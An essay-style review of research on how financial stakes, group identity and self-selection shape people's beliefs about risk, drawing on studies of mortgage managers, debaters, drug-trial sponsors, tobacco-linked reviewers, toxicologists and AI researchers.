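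Cheng and colleagues used home purchases to study a whole group. They collected the property records of 400 managers, most of them vice presidents or managing directors. They drew the names at random from the 1,760 people registered for the industry's 2006 conference, but deliberately included more from the firms most closely linked to the crisis. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers, matching the lawyers to the managers by age and place of work.

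| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of a second or more expensive home in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Simulated return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Effect of trading, compared with keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

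In 2005, the managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjustment for age and for already owning several homes. Trading also cost the managers 2.7 points more than it cost the analysts, after adjustment for age. Both differences were statistically significant. The managers differed less from the lawyers, and those differences were not significant, so the evidence that the managers were *unusually* optimistic rests mainly on the comparison with analysts. Neither comparison showed any sign that the managers foresaw the crash.

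The managers may have bought homes only because they were getting richer. Among buyers whose mortgages the researchers could trace, average income at the time of purchase was higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, by about $92,000 for managers and $58,000 for analysts. But managers who expected a crash should also have expected smaller bonuses, and so should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price managers paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. The rate at which they sold homes bought during the boom was also high in 2007–2009, which suggests they had expected the good years to last.

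The gap between managers' and analysts' home purchases was largest in Southern California, where the housing bubble was also largest. House prices in Los Angeles rose by over 170 per cent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 40 per cent. In 2004–2005, managers in Southern California made about 22 more purchases per 100 homeowners each year than analysts did, compared with between 5 and 6 more in the New York area. The Californian figure comes from only 52 people. The results were less clear for managers and analysts who worked at the same firms. The managers bought significantly more homes in 2002–2003 and 2006–2007, but the difference in 2004–2005 was small and could have been due to chance.

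The managers included 161 people who worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 who worked for firms that invested in them. When trading their own homes, the issuers performed 6 percentage points worse than the investors. If the issuers had known they were selling rubbish, as many people believe, and had expected the wider market to suffer, they should have been more careful with their homes than the investors were. The difference is what we would expect from motivated reasoning, because people who sold mortgage securities had the most to gain from believing in them.

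Self-selection would also predict the managers' home purchases. People who expected house prices to keep rising may have been drawn to mortgage finance, and the most optimistic of them to selling. The managers could also have made an ordinary mistake. American house prices had long been rising nationally, and someone with no stake in the matter might have expected that to continue. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could not distinguish between reasons for failing to foresee the crash. Gneezy and colleagues could decide which advisers learned about the dollar first, but nobody assigned the managers to their jobs at random. The managers' home purchases are evidence that most of them were sincere, but much weaker evidence about why they were wrong.

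Whether people are insincere or sincerely mistaken matters when choosing a remedy. Cheng and colleagues warned that changing how Wall Street pays people, for example by giving them more restricted stock, may not be enough to prevent another crisis. Having to share the losses may stop someone who knows she is taking a reckless risk, but someone who sincerely believes the risk is small may take it anyway.

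### From one dollar to years of pay

Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections earns $200,000 a year and holds unvested shares worth $600,000, which is 600,000 times the advisers' commission. The effect on her beliefs can't be 600,000 times as large. A $1 commission raised the share of advisers recommending A from 33 per cent to just over 60, and at that rate about $2.50 would have led every adviser to recommend it. The effect has to level off, but nobody knows where it would do so for a sincere belief about a dangerous technology.

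A larger stake may change beliefs more. The engineer has years to select her evidence, whereas the advisers made one quick comparison, and her evidence is more open to interpretation than the odds in a lottery. But a fortune in shares is hard to overlook, and may make her and her colleagues more suspicious of her judgement. Her expert knowledge may limit what she can believe, or help her find better excuses. And if the stake is large enough, more people may be willing to lie outright, so a larger share of the optimistic statements would be insincere.

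The size of the distortion is as uncertain as its frequency. The commission experiment counted how many advisers chose A, and some may have needed only a slight push. In Berlin, the average estimate of success was about 44 per cent when investors bore the whole loss, and putting another person at risk raised it by about 4 points, which lowered the estimated odds of failure by roughly 15 per cent. If the engineer's stake lowered her estimated odds of a disaster by the same proportion, an honest estimate of 10 per cent would become about 8.6 per cent. It would take about 14 successive reductions of that size to reach the 1 per cent she gave the journalist. The laboratory results make some distortion plausible, but they do not show that it could account for a tenfold difference.

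The experiments also relied mostly on students and online workers, who had no professional reputation to protect and would never see the consequences of their judgements. Participants in Berlin earned €38 on average for about two hours. The optimism reappeared when the same researchers ran new sessions in 2021, two years after the first, but a replication by another team would be stronger support. The independent repeat of the lawsuit experiment found a smaller effect than the original, so it would be unwise to treat any figure here as exact. Little and Nunnari's mixed results also suggest that a motive that matters in one setting may have little effect in another.

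Shares also differ from a commission because they may become worthless if the product fails, whereas the advisers kept their dollar however badly the client's investment turned out. The engineer therefore has a financial reason to be accurate that the advisers lacked. That reason is weaker if she can sell her shares before the product fails, or if the harm would fall mostly on strangers without hurting the company.

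## How do identity and group membership shape judgement when no money is involved?

At international debating competitions, the organisers assign each team a side at random, and debaters earn nothing by coming to believe in their side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2022) used these competitions to test whether having to argue for a position is enough to change a person's beliefs. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, two in person and two online. The debates covered 19 motions, on subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies.

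### Fifteen minutes on one side

The debaters learned the motion, then had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. Just before the debate, they answered three kinds of question:

- How likely is a certain factual statement to be true? Each statement would help one side. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, one statement was that over 35 per cent of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the passport-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.
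- How likely is it that teams arguing for the motion will win most of the debates in the *other* rooms? Because the question left out their own debate, confidence in their own skill could not affect the answer.
- How would you divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matches one side of the motion?

Before the debaters knew their sides, those who would argue for the motion and those who would argue against it had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion put the chance that the facts favoured it about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and the motion's chance of winning in the other rooms about 6 points higher. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Schwardmann and colleagues found no significant difference in donations at this stage.

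An hour of debate did not remove the gaps:

| Gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the motion (online competitions only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps (not significant) | 0.20 steps |

None of the changes between the two surveys was statistically significant. Those who debated online could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8, so the debaters had been listening. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent of its earlier size.

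Debaters had a better chance of winning a cash prize if their answers were more accurate. In the online competitions, the researchers randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was no smaller with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, so the larger prize may have weakened the effect, but the drop could also have been due to chance.

The gaps arose partly because debaters thought of about one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not allow for this when judging the motion. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the gap in confidence. Self-selection cannot explain either gap, because the debaters did not choose their sides. They also knew the assignment was random, so they could not take it as a hint about which side was right.

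Like the debaters, an employee who has to defend a product to regulators or journalists spends her preparation time looking for arguments on one side, whether or not she owns shares.

The parallel is weak. The debaters knew little about most of the facts, whereas an engineer may have years of test results that limit what she can believe. They also never had to act on their answers. On the other hand, they changed sides from one debate to another, while an employee may defend the same product for a decade and see it as part of who she is. Schwardmann and colleagues called it speculative to extend their results to sellers and entrepreneurs.

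The effect was also only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. If the two sides moved equally, each moved by about 3.5 points, about as little as the Berlin investors did when someone else stood to lose.

Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others, but they were no less biased in their confidence. The judges at the online competitions, who were experienced debaters, predicted both effects and overestimated the first. So debaters show the bias even though people in the debating world know about it.

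### A career already invested

People can feel the discomfort of cognitive dissonance even when they don't have to persuade anyone. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. The participants later rated how interesting the task had been on a scale from −5 to 5. According to a summary by Schwardmann and colleagues, those paid $1 rated it 1.8 points higher than those who weren't paid, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher.

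The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. People who had lied for $1 lacked that excuse, and could relieve their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so dull. Alternatively, they may have felt no discomfort and inferred from their own behaviour that they must have liked the task. The experiment was small, with 40 people in each comparison, and offered no reward for honest ratings.

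If the usual explanation is right, higher pay does not always distort people's beliefs more. An engineer with a huge salary can admit to herself that she does the job for the money. A colleague who took a pay cut to work on the same technology has a stronger need to believe that it is safe and worthwhile.

Years of work create a similar need. Suppose the engineer has no shares but has spent six years learning skills that are useful only for this kind of product. If the product is too dangerous to use, those years were wasted. In Bénabou's model of motivated beliefs, the incentive to deny bad news is proportional to how much a person has invested and cannot recover. It also grows with the difference between the investment's value if the news is good and its value if the news is bad. A graduate in her first month has much less to lose by concluding that she joined the wrong field.

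People also want to think of themselves as good, and someone who believes she helped endanger strangers will find that difficult. Bénabou describes an experiment by Li (2012) on how people remember treating others badly. One player decided whether to trust another, who could then repay the trust or betray it. The experimenters asked the players about the game immediately afterwards, then again after 7 and 43 days. Players who had acted unkindly came to see their actions as less unkind over time.

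A person can also relieve dissonance by changing what she does. An engineer who wants to be a good person might refuse to sign off on a test, move to a safety team or resign. She is more likely to change her belief instead when those options would require sacrifice and the evidence is unclear. Someone who has spent ten years of her career warning about a technology would also find it painful to learn that the danger was small.

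### Group loyalty and numerical skill

People may also handle evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group or their picture of themselves, which is called identity-protective cognition. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explained why this might make sense for an individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' trust, and even her job, if her group rejects that opinion. They added that such conflicts are rare because very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work.

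Their experiment tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this pressure. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional study. Some saw a study of a skin cream, and others saw a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They designed the table to mislead anyone who read it hastily. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. These figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it and 84 per cent of those without. A reader who compares only 223 with 107 might conclude that gun control increases crime.

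People with high numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to use numbers, did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, liberals and conservatives disagreed about what the table showed, and the disagreement was largest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their side. If so, technical training could make engineers better at defending a convenient belief.

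Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning in general, but did not find more of it among the most numerate people. Kahan objected, in correspondence included in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample and design differed from his. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reviewed the other attempts in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* and listed one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed results came from a preregistered replication, in which the researchers commit to their method and analysis in advance.

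Stagnaro and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test, designed to meet Kahan's objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control alone, the political gap was smaller among the more numerate, though this difference was not statistically significant.

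The bias therefore has better support than the claim that skill makes it worse. The bias might partly reflect what people already believed about the topic, a problem Tappin and colleagues had raised about earlier experiments. But when Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for those beliefs, the political gap fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, reached a similar conclusion from three studies with 2,799 participants. Regardless of numeracy, people were more often right when the data suited their politics, but they had not reasoned better and often gave an invalid reason for the correct answer. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

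These results suggest that technical skill makes people more accurate without removing their preference for welcome answers, but none of the studies tested engineers on their own products. An engineer's opinion may affect whether a product launches, which gives her a reason to be accurate that a voter lacks. An opinion about whether a relay sticks in the cold is also unlikely to become a sign of loyalty, though an opinion about whether the company's work is good for the world could more easily become one.

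### When denial spreads

A group can also come to share a false belief without any wish to conform. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled how this could happen among people who work on a joint project:

1. Everyone receives the same news about the project, which is either good or bad.
2. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or manages to ignore, misread or forget it.
3. Those who accept bad news stop putting effort into the project, and those who deny it carry on.
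4. Until the project ends, each person lives with hope or dread about the outcome.
5. Each person's outcome depends partly on her own effort and partly on everyone else's.

Suppose the engineer learns that her company's product has a serious fault. If her colleagues accept the news, they will stop work and limit the damage, and she can face the facts without much dread. If they deny it, they will keep spending money on a product that may ruin the company, and she will suffer the consequences even if she stops work herself. Their denial makes the truth more frightening, which gives her a stronger reason to avoid it. If she denies the fault too, she makes the truth harder for the next person to face.

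In Bénabou's model, the strength of this effect is proportional to:

s × (1 − α) × (−θ)

Here s is how much hope and dread matter to her, 1 − α is the share of her outcome that depends on her colleagues, and θ is the value of continued effort when the news is bad. If that effort does harm, θ is negative and the whole expression is positive, so her colleagues' denial makes her more likely to deny the news too.

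As an invented example, if s is 1, 1 − α is 0.5 and θ is −20, denial becomes more attractive by 10 when someone moves from a workplace where nobody else denies the news to one where everybody else does. If accepting the news is better by 5 in the first workplace, denial is better by 5 in the second, and the tipping point is half the workforce. If fewer than half are in denial, they will tend to accept the news, and if more than half are, the rest will tend to join them. The same people with the same evidence could therefore end up either accepting the news or denying it.

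Now suppose the news is only that the product will sell less well than everyone hoped but is still worth building. Colleagues who ignore the news work harder and make the outcome *better* for her, so θ is positive. With θ at 20, each extra person in denial makes the news easier for others to accept. If denial is better than accepting the news by 5 when nobody else is in denial, it is worse by 5 when everybody else is, so it should stop spreading at about half the workforce.

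The model predicts that harmful denial spreads more easily when people share a fate and have few ways to escape it. An engineer with a good offer from another company has less reason to deny that her employer is in trouble. But a new job would not protect her from an engineered pathogen or another disaster that affected everyone. Her prospects would still depend on what her former colleagues and their competitors did.

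Beliefs are also likely to pass down a hierarchy more than up it. A manager who ignores bad news can do great damage to her staff, while one junior employee who ignores it can do little damage to the manager. Staff therefore find bad news hardest to accept when their manager is ignoring it.

The evidence for the model is much weaker than the evidence from the debating study. Bénabou cites cases such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where investigators blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". But those investigators, like those who examined the earlier Challenger launch, already knew the outcome. Colleagues may also agree because they trust each other's expertise, or keep quiet to protect their careers. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing whether staff privately raise their estimates of the risk when they get better job offers elsewhere. They would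 if the model is right, whereas people who had merely been keeping quiet would already have had high private estimates.

### How the average can change when nobody's mind does

Self-selection can also shift the average opinion within a company over time. Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 staff put the risk of a disaster at 5 per cent and the other 50 put it at 25 per cent. The average is 15 per cent. Thirty of the worried employees then leave, and the company replaces them with people who put the risk at 5 per cent:

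| | Staff at 5% | Staff at 25% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 15% |
| After | 80 | 20 | 9% |

The difference between the two averages could arise because staff found new evidence, because they talked themselves into optimism, or because some of them left. Distinguishing these explanations requires following individuals over time, including those who left. Resignations from AI companies over safety could shift an average in this way. The shift may be for the better if the true risk is 5 per cent, and for the worse if it is 25.

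Departures can also combine with the other effects. Worried employees were half the staff, but the 20 who remain are only a fifth. If some of the optimists are in denial, Bénabou's model implies that more of the 20 may join them. If low estimates have become a sign of loyalty, the 20 also have more to lose by disagreeing.

### Conscientious employees and a reckless company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay about AI companies, extends this reasoning from what staff believe to what a company does. It observes that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances, so a company that cared only about money would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Nearly all its employees might find that appalling, but the essay describes several ways the company could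 do it anyway, without anyone planning it.

Selective hiring can lower a staff's average estimate of risk even if every employee is sincere. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent, and people's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent. If only those with estimates below 6 per cent will take the job, the staff's average estimate will be 3 per cent.

Employees who do see the danger may be easy to replace. If one engineer refuses to work on a product and the company gives her job to someone who will, she loses her salary and the launch still goes ahead. Thirty engineers who refused together might stop the launch, but each would have to trust the others to follow through. According to the essay, even a single refusal has some effect, because finding a replacement takes time and the new person will probably be less skilled.

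Information may also be divided among teams. In the shutdown example, one team might know that the relay sticks in cold weather, another that the company plans to sell the product in Norway, and a third that the latest design has no manual switch. Each fact seems harmless to the team that knows it, and only someone who knew all three would see that the product could fail with no way to turn it off.

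The essay offers these mechanisms as possibilities and does not measure how much each one matters. A commenter who wrote as an OpenAI employee thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join and others leave because of the stress. The commenter doubted that dividing up information made much difference to who was worried, and said people rarely lost their jobs for caring about the risk. This is one person's impression of one company, but it supports the argument about who joins and leaves more than the argument about secrecy.

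The commenter also guessed that most colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously, and that perhaps a majority did not believe their company would build AI as capable as a human. Many simply enjoyed writing code or wanted to be part of something important. Someone who has never taken the danger seriously has no unwelcome belief to avoid, so her calm may not come from dissonance or denial.

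## Do people paid by an industry rate its risks lower than others do?

People paid by an industry usually rate its risks lower than others do, but the size of the gap varies widely. Company-sponsored drug studies are about a quarter more likely than others to report that the drug works. Toxicologists who work in industry are less ready than their peers to accept animal evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Reviewers with ties to tobacco companies were far more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. However, AI researchers in companies and universities gave similar answers to several of the questions in a large 2024 survey.

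Nobody assigned these people to their employers at random, so self-selection and inside knowledge could also explain the gaps.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

The most evidence comes from medicine, because most clinical trial reports name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

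| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

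A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of independent studies favour a product, about 64% of company-sponsored studies do.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared company-sponsored studies with others on harms, and the confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies could be a third less likely to report favourable results, or nearly three times as likely. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality. Medical research therefore shows that sponsors' studies make products look more effective, but there is little evidence on whether they also make products look less dangerous.

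Company funding was also associated with favourable results in the most cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials that companies funded alone and about 80 per cent of those they funded jointly with others. The pattern is less consistent in surgery. Of the 11 earlier studies of surgical research listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, five found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

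### How sponsors get favourable results

A company can influence the published evidence about its product by choosing which questions to study, how to design the trials, which results to publish and how to interpret them. It can do most of this without anyone being mistaken about the evidence.

A company chooses which of its drugs to test, and has a reason to spend its money on those most likely to work. If it chooses well, its knowledge will make its trials succeed more often than other people's. But it can also choose an easy test, such as comparing its drug with a weak competitor.

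*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, instead of the outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Because nearly all the trials did this, it cannot explain a difference between sponsors, but it shows that a whole field can study an easier question than the one that matters to patients. Of the 95 trials that disclosed company funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had helped in some way, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or writing the article.

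Company-sponsored trials are generally run at least as carefully as other trials. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well researchers randomised patients, concealed which treatment the next patient would get, or followed patients up. Company-sponsored trials did better on blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain why these trials had more favourable results. A trial can pass these checks and still compare the sponsor's drug with too low a dose of its competitor.

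Companies can also leave trials with unfavourable results unpublished. Suppose companies and universities each run 100 trials, and 50 in each group favour the product. The universities publish everything, while the companies publish all 50 favourable trials but only 29 of the others. Readers then see favourable results in 50 per cent of the university trials and 63 per cent of the company trials, a ratio of 1.27. This matches the ratio in the real data, although nobody has misread any results. Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials were no more prone to selective outcome reporting, which means leaving out some of the results of a published trial, but that comparison would not detect trials that were never published.

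Finally, researchers have to interpret their results. Conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83. If conclusions match results in 90 per cent of independent studies, that ratio implies that they match in about 75 per cent of company-sponsored ones. Motivated reasoning is a natural explanation here, since the researchers had the results in front of them, but a company's marketing staff could also have helped with the wording.

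Interpretation seems to account for only a small part of the difference between company-sponsored studies and others. Company-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions, but they were also 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results. The two ratios come from different sets of papers, so the comparison is rough.

Self-deception can influence the earlier decisions too. A scientist may sincerely think that a weak competitor is the natural comparison, and a manager who shelves a disappointing trial may have persuaded himself that it was badly run. But a company can also make the same choices deliberately, and it may know more than it admits, as Exxon's internal climate forecasts suggest. The trial record can't show whether people deceived themselves or acted deliberately.

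### Reviews of passive smoking

Review articles are a better test of interpretation because their authors run no trials and can all draw on the same published research. For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find.

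Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of these, 39 concluded that it was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only a tie to the industry was associated with finding no harm. The odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high for authors with such ties as for other authors (95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

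An odds ratio of 88.4 compares the odds of finding no harm, not the probabilities. If one in ten unaffiliated authors found no harm (odds of 1 to 9), the odds for industry-affiliated authors would be almost 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the probability would be about 65 per cent, so the effect is very large even though its exact size is very uncertain.

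The difference may not be entirely due to industry ties changing authors' beliefs. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they were known to have received tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities, which doesn't show whether the money or the opinion came first. Tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, or found people who would write what they were paid to write. They could also have changed the minds of scientists who started out undecided.

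The result may also be unusual. *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) found it uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts were associated with the reviews' results, but still advised readers to treat conflicted authors' conclusions with scepticism. Systematic reviews follow a set procedure for finding and assessing studies, which may leave their authors less freedom than ordinary reviews do.

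### Toxicologists in industry, government and universities

Surveys of toxicologists compare the opinions of people with similar training but different employers. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), a short version of a 1992 article, describes a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) describes a 1993 survey of Canada's toxicology society, which asked similar questions and received 150 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1994 survey of the British toxicology society, which received 312 replies, or 36 per cent.

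Toxicologists in all three countries said whether they agreed with two statements about animal tests. The general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The cancer statement was that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

| Percentage who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
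|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer statement | 22.0 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| Canada, general statement | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.7 |
| Canada, cancer statement | 42.1 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
| Britain, general statement | 51.7 | 50.0 | 36.9 |
| Britain, cancer statement | 29.7 | 35.2 | 39.3 |

Toxicologists in industry were somewhat more confident in animal tests than others were in the United States, had at least average confidence in Britain, and had nearly as much as anyone else in Canada. But in every country they were the least willing to accept a test that had found cancer. In Canada, agreement among industry toxicologists was 26 points lower for the statement about tests that found cancer than for the one about animal tests in general, while in the other two groups it was 12 or 13 points lower. In Britain, it was 22 points lower in industry, 15 points lower in government and 2 points higher in universities.

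We would expect this if their employers' interests had influenced them. A company that tests a chemical on animals wants people to trust the test if it finds nothing and to doubt it if it finds cancer.

However, there are good reasons to doubt a cancer finding. Researchers often give animals very high doses, and 86 per cent of the British toxicologists agreed that some of the resulting cancers come from effects that occur only at those doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products, so they may have known more about this problem. They may also have started out more confident that ordinary chemicals were safe, which would make it reasonable to examine a cancer finding more closely.

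Government toxicologists are a useful comparison because many of them assess risks for a living but have no product to sell. In the United States and Canada, they answered the cancer statement much as academics did, which fits the idea that the industry's interests had an effect. In Britain, they fell between academics and industry toxicologists on the cancer statement and were close to industry toxicologists on the general one, so practical experience may matter more there. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so a 16-point difference between them could be due to chance.

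British academics also rated the risks of things that chemical companies do not sell higher than people in industry did. When Slovic and colleagues asked about 29 hazards, academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate alcohol, sunbathing and nuclear power as moderate or high risks. They also saw more risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, where the industry does have a stake. A wish to defend one's employer would not directly explain the gaps on alcohol and sunbathing. People who are more relaxed about risk may choose to work in industry, or the work may make them more relaxed about risk in general.

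Women rated most hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38 per cent of the academics but only 23 per cent of those in industry. Even so, this can explain little of the difference. If women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, their larger share among the academics would create a gap of only 3 points between the two groups. It would create a gap of 15 points only if practically every woman and no man called the hazard serious.

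Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company and found that they saw even less risk than toxicologists as a whole. The managers' views were similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government, but not those in academia. This is consistent with pay or position affecting how people judge risk, although 19 people from one company are a very small sample.

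The result depends heavily on the comparison group. For 36 of 38 hazards, members of the Canadian public were more likely than toxicologists to rate the risk as high, and they were much less sensitive to dose. Much of this gap also exists between the public and academic toxicologists, who have no chemicals to sell. Anyone who compares industry scientists directly with the public will therefore attribute some of the effect of expertise to pay.

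### Training and distance from the work

How scientists rate risks can depend on their field as well as their employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially from nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Physicists and engineers may know more about how to contain the waste, and life scientists more about what radiation does to the body, so it's unclear which group's judgement is better informed.

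People usually choose a field before they choose an employer. If nuclear companies hire mostly engineers, and engineers already worry less about nuclear waste than other scientists do, the companies' staff could be calmer about it even if the job changed nobody's mind. A fair comparison would be between engineers inside and outside the industry.

Scientists' values can also influence their judgements of risk, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise, according to *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*. Judging the long-term safety of buried waste is one example, because nobody can test a burial site over ten thousand years.

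In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) proposed that the people who produce the knowledge about a technology are often quite uncertain about it, because they know how much judgement went into the figures. People one step away, who rely on the technology but do not do the tests, are more certain. People who are further away or opposed to it are also uncertain. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. MacKenzie drew on research that included work on the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, and his proposal challenged the assumption that people closer to a technology are always more confident in it.

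If MacKenzie is right, treating everyone at a company as one group can mislead. The engineer who timed the shutdown system knows that the sensor might be faulty, but the executive who reads her summary sees only that the system passed. A survey of the company might therefore find more confidence if it asked mostly executives than if it asked mostly engineers. The 19 chemical managers may be an example of this confidence, but they also had more to gain than most toxicologists, so their distance from the technical work and their incentives both predict their low estimates of risk.

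Being certain is also different from thinking that a risk is small. One engineer could be sure that the risk of a disaster is 10 per cent, while another thinks it is probably 1 per cent but could be anywhere from zero to 20. To test for a trough, researchers would have to ask people both how large they think the risk is and how sure they are.

### AI researchers

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently co-authored papers on AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the share who started the survey. About 5.3 per cent finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

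Overall, 87 per cent of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Most of the researchers worked outside industry, so company pay cannot be the main reason for the difference. Greater knowledge or self-selection could explain it.

Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2 per cent of researchers in universities. Both differences are in the direction their employers would presumably prefer.

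Other answers don't fit that pattern well. Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent compared with 4) and somewhat more likely to name jobs (9 per cent compared with 7). Similar proportions in each sector said that most people do not understand AI's potential risks. On training data, where companies have a direct financial interest, 43 per cent of industry researchers thought that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to use text and images, compared with 47 per cent of academics, but the difference was not significant.

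Only about 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their greatest worry. The others did not necessarily think the risk was negligible, since someone who worries most about criminals using AI today could also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent of AI researchers did so in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are.

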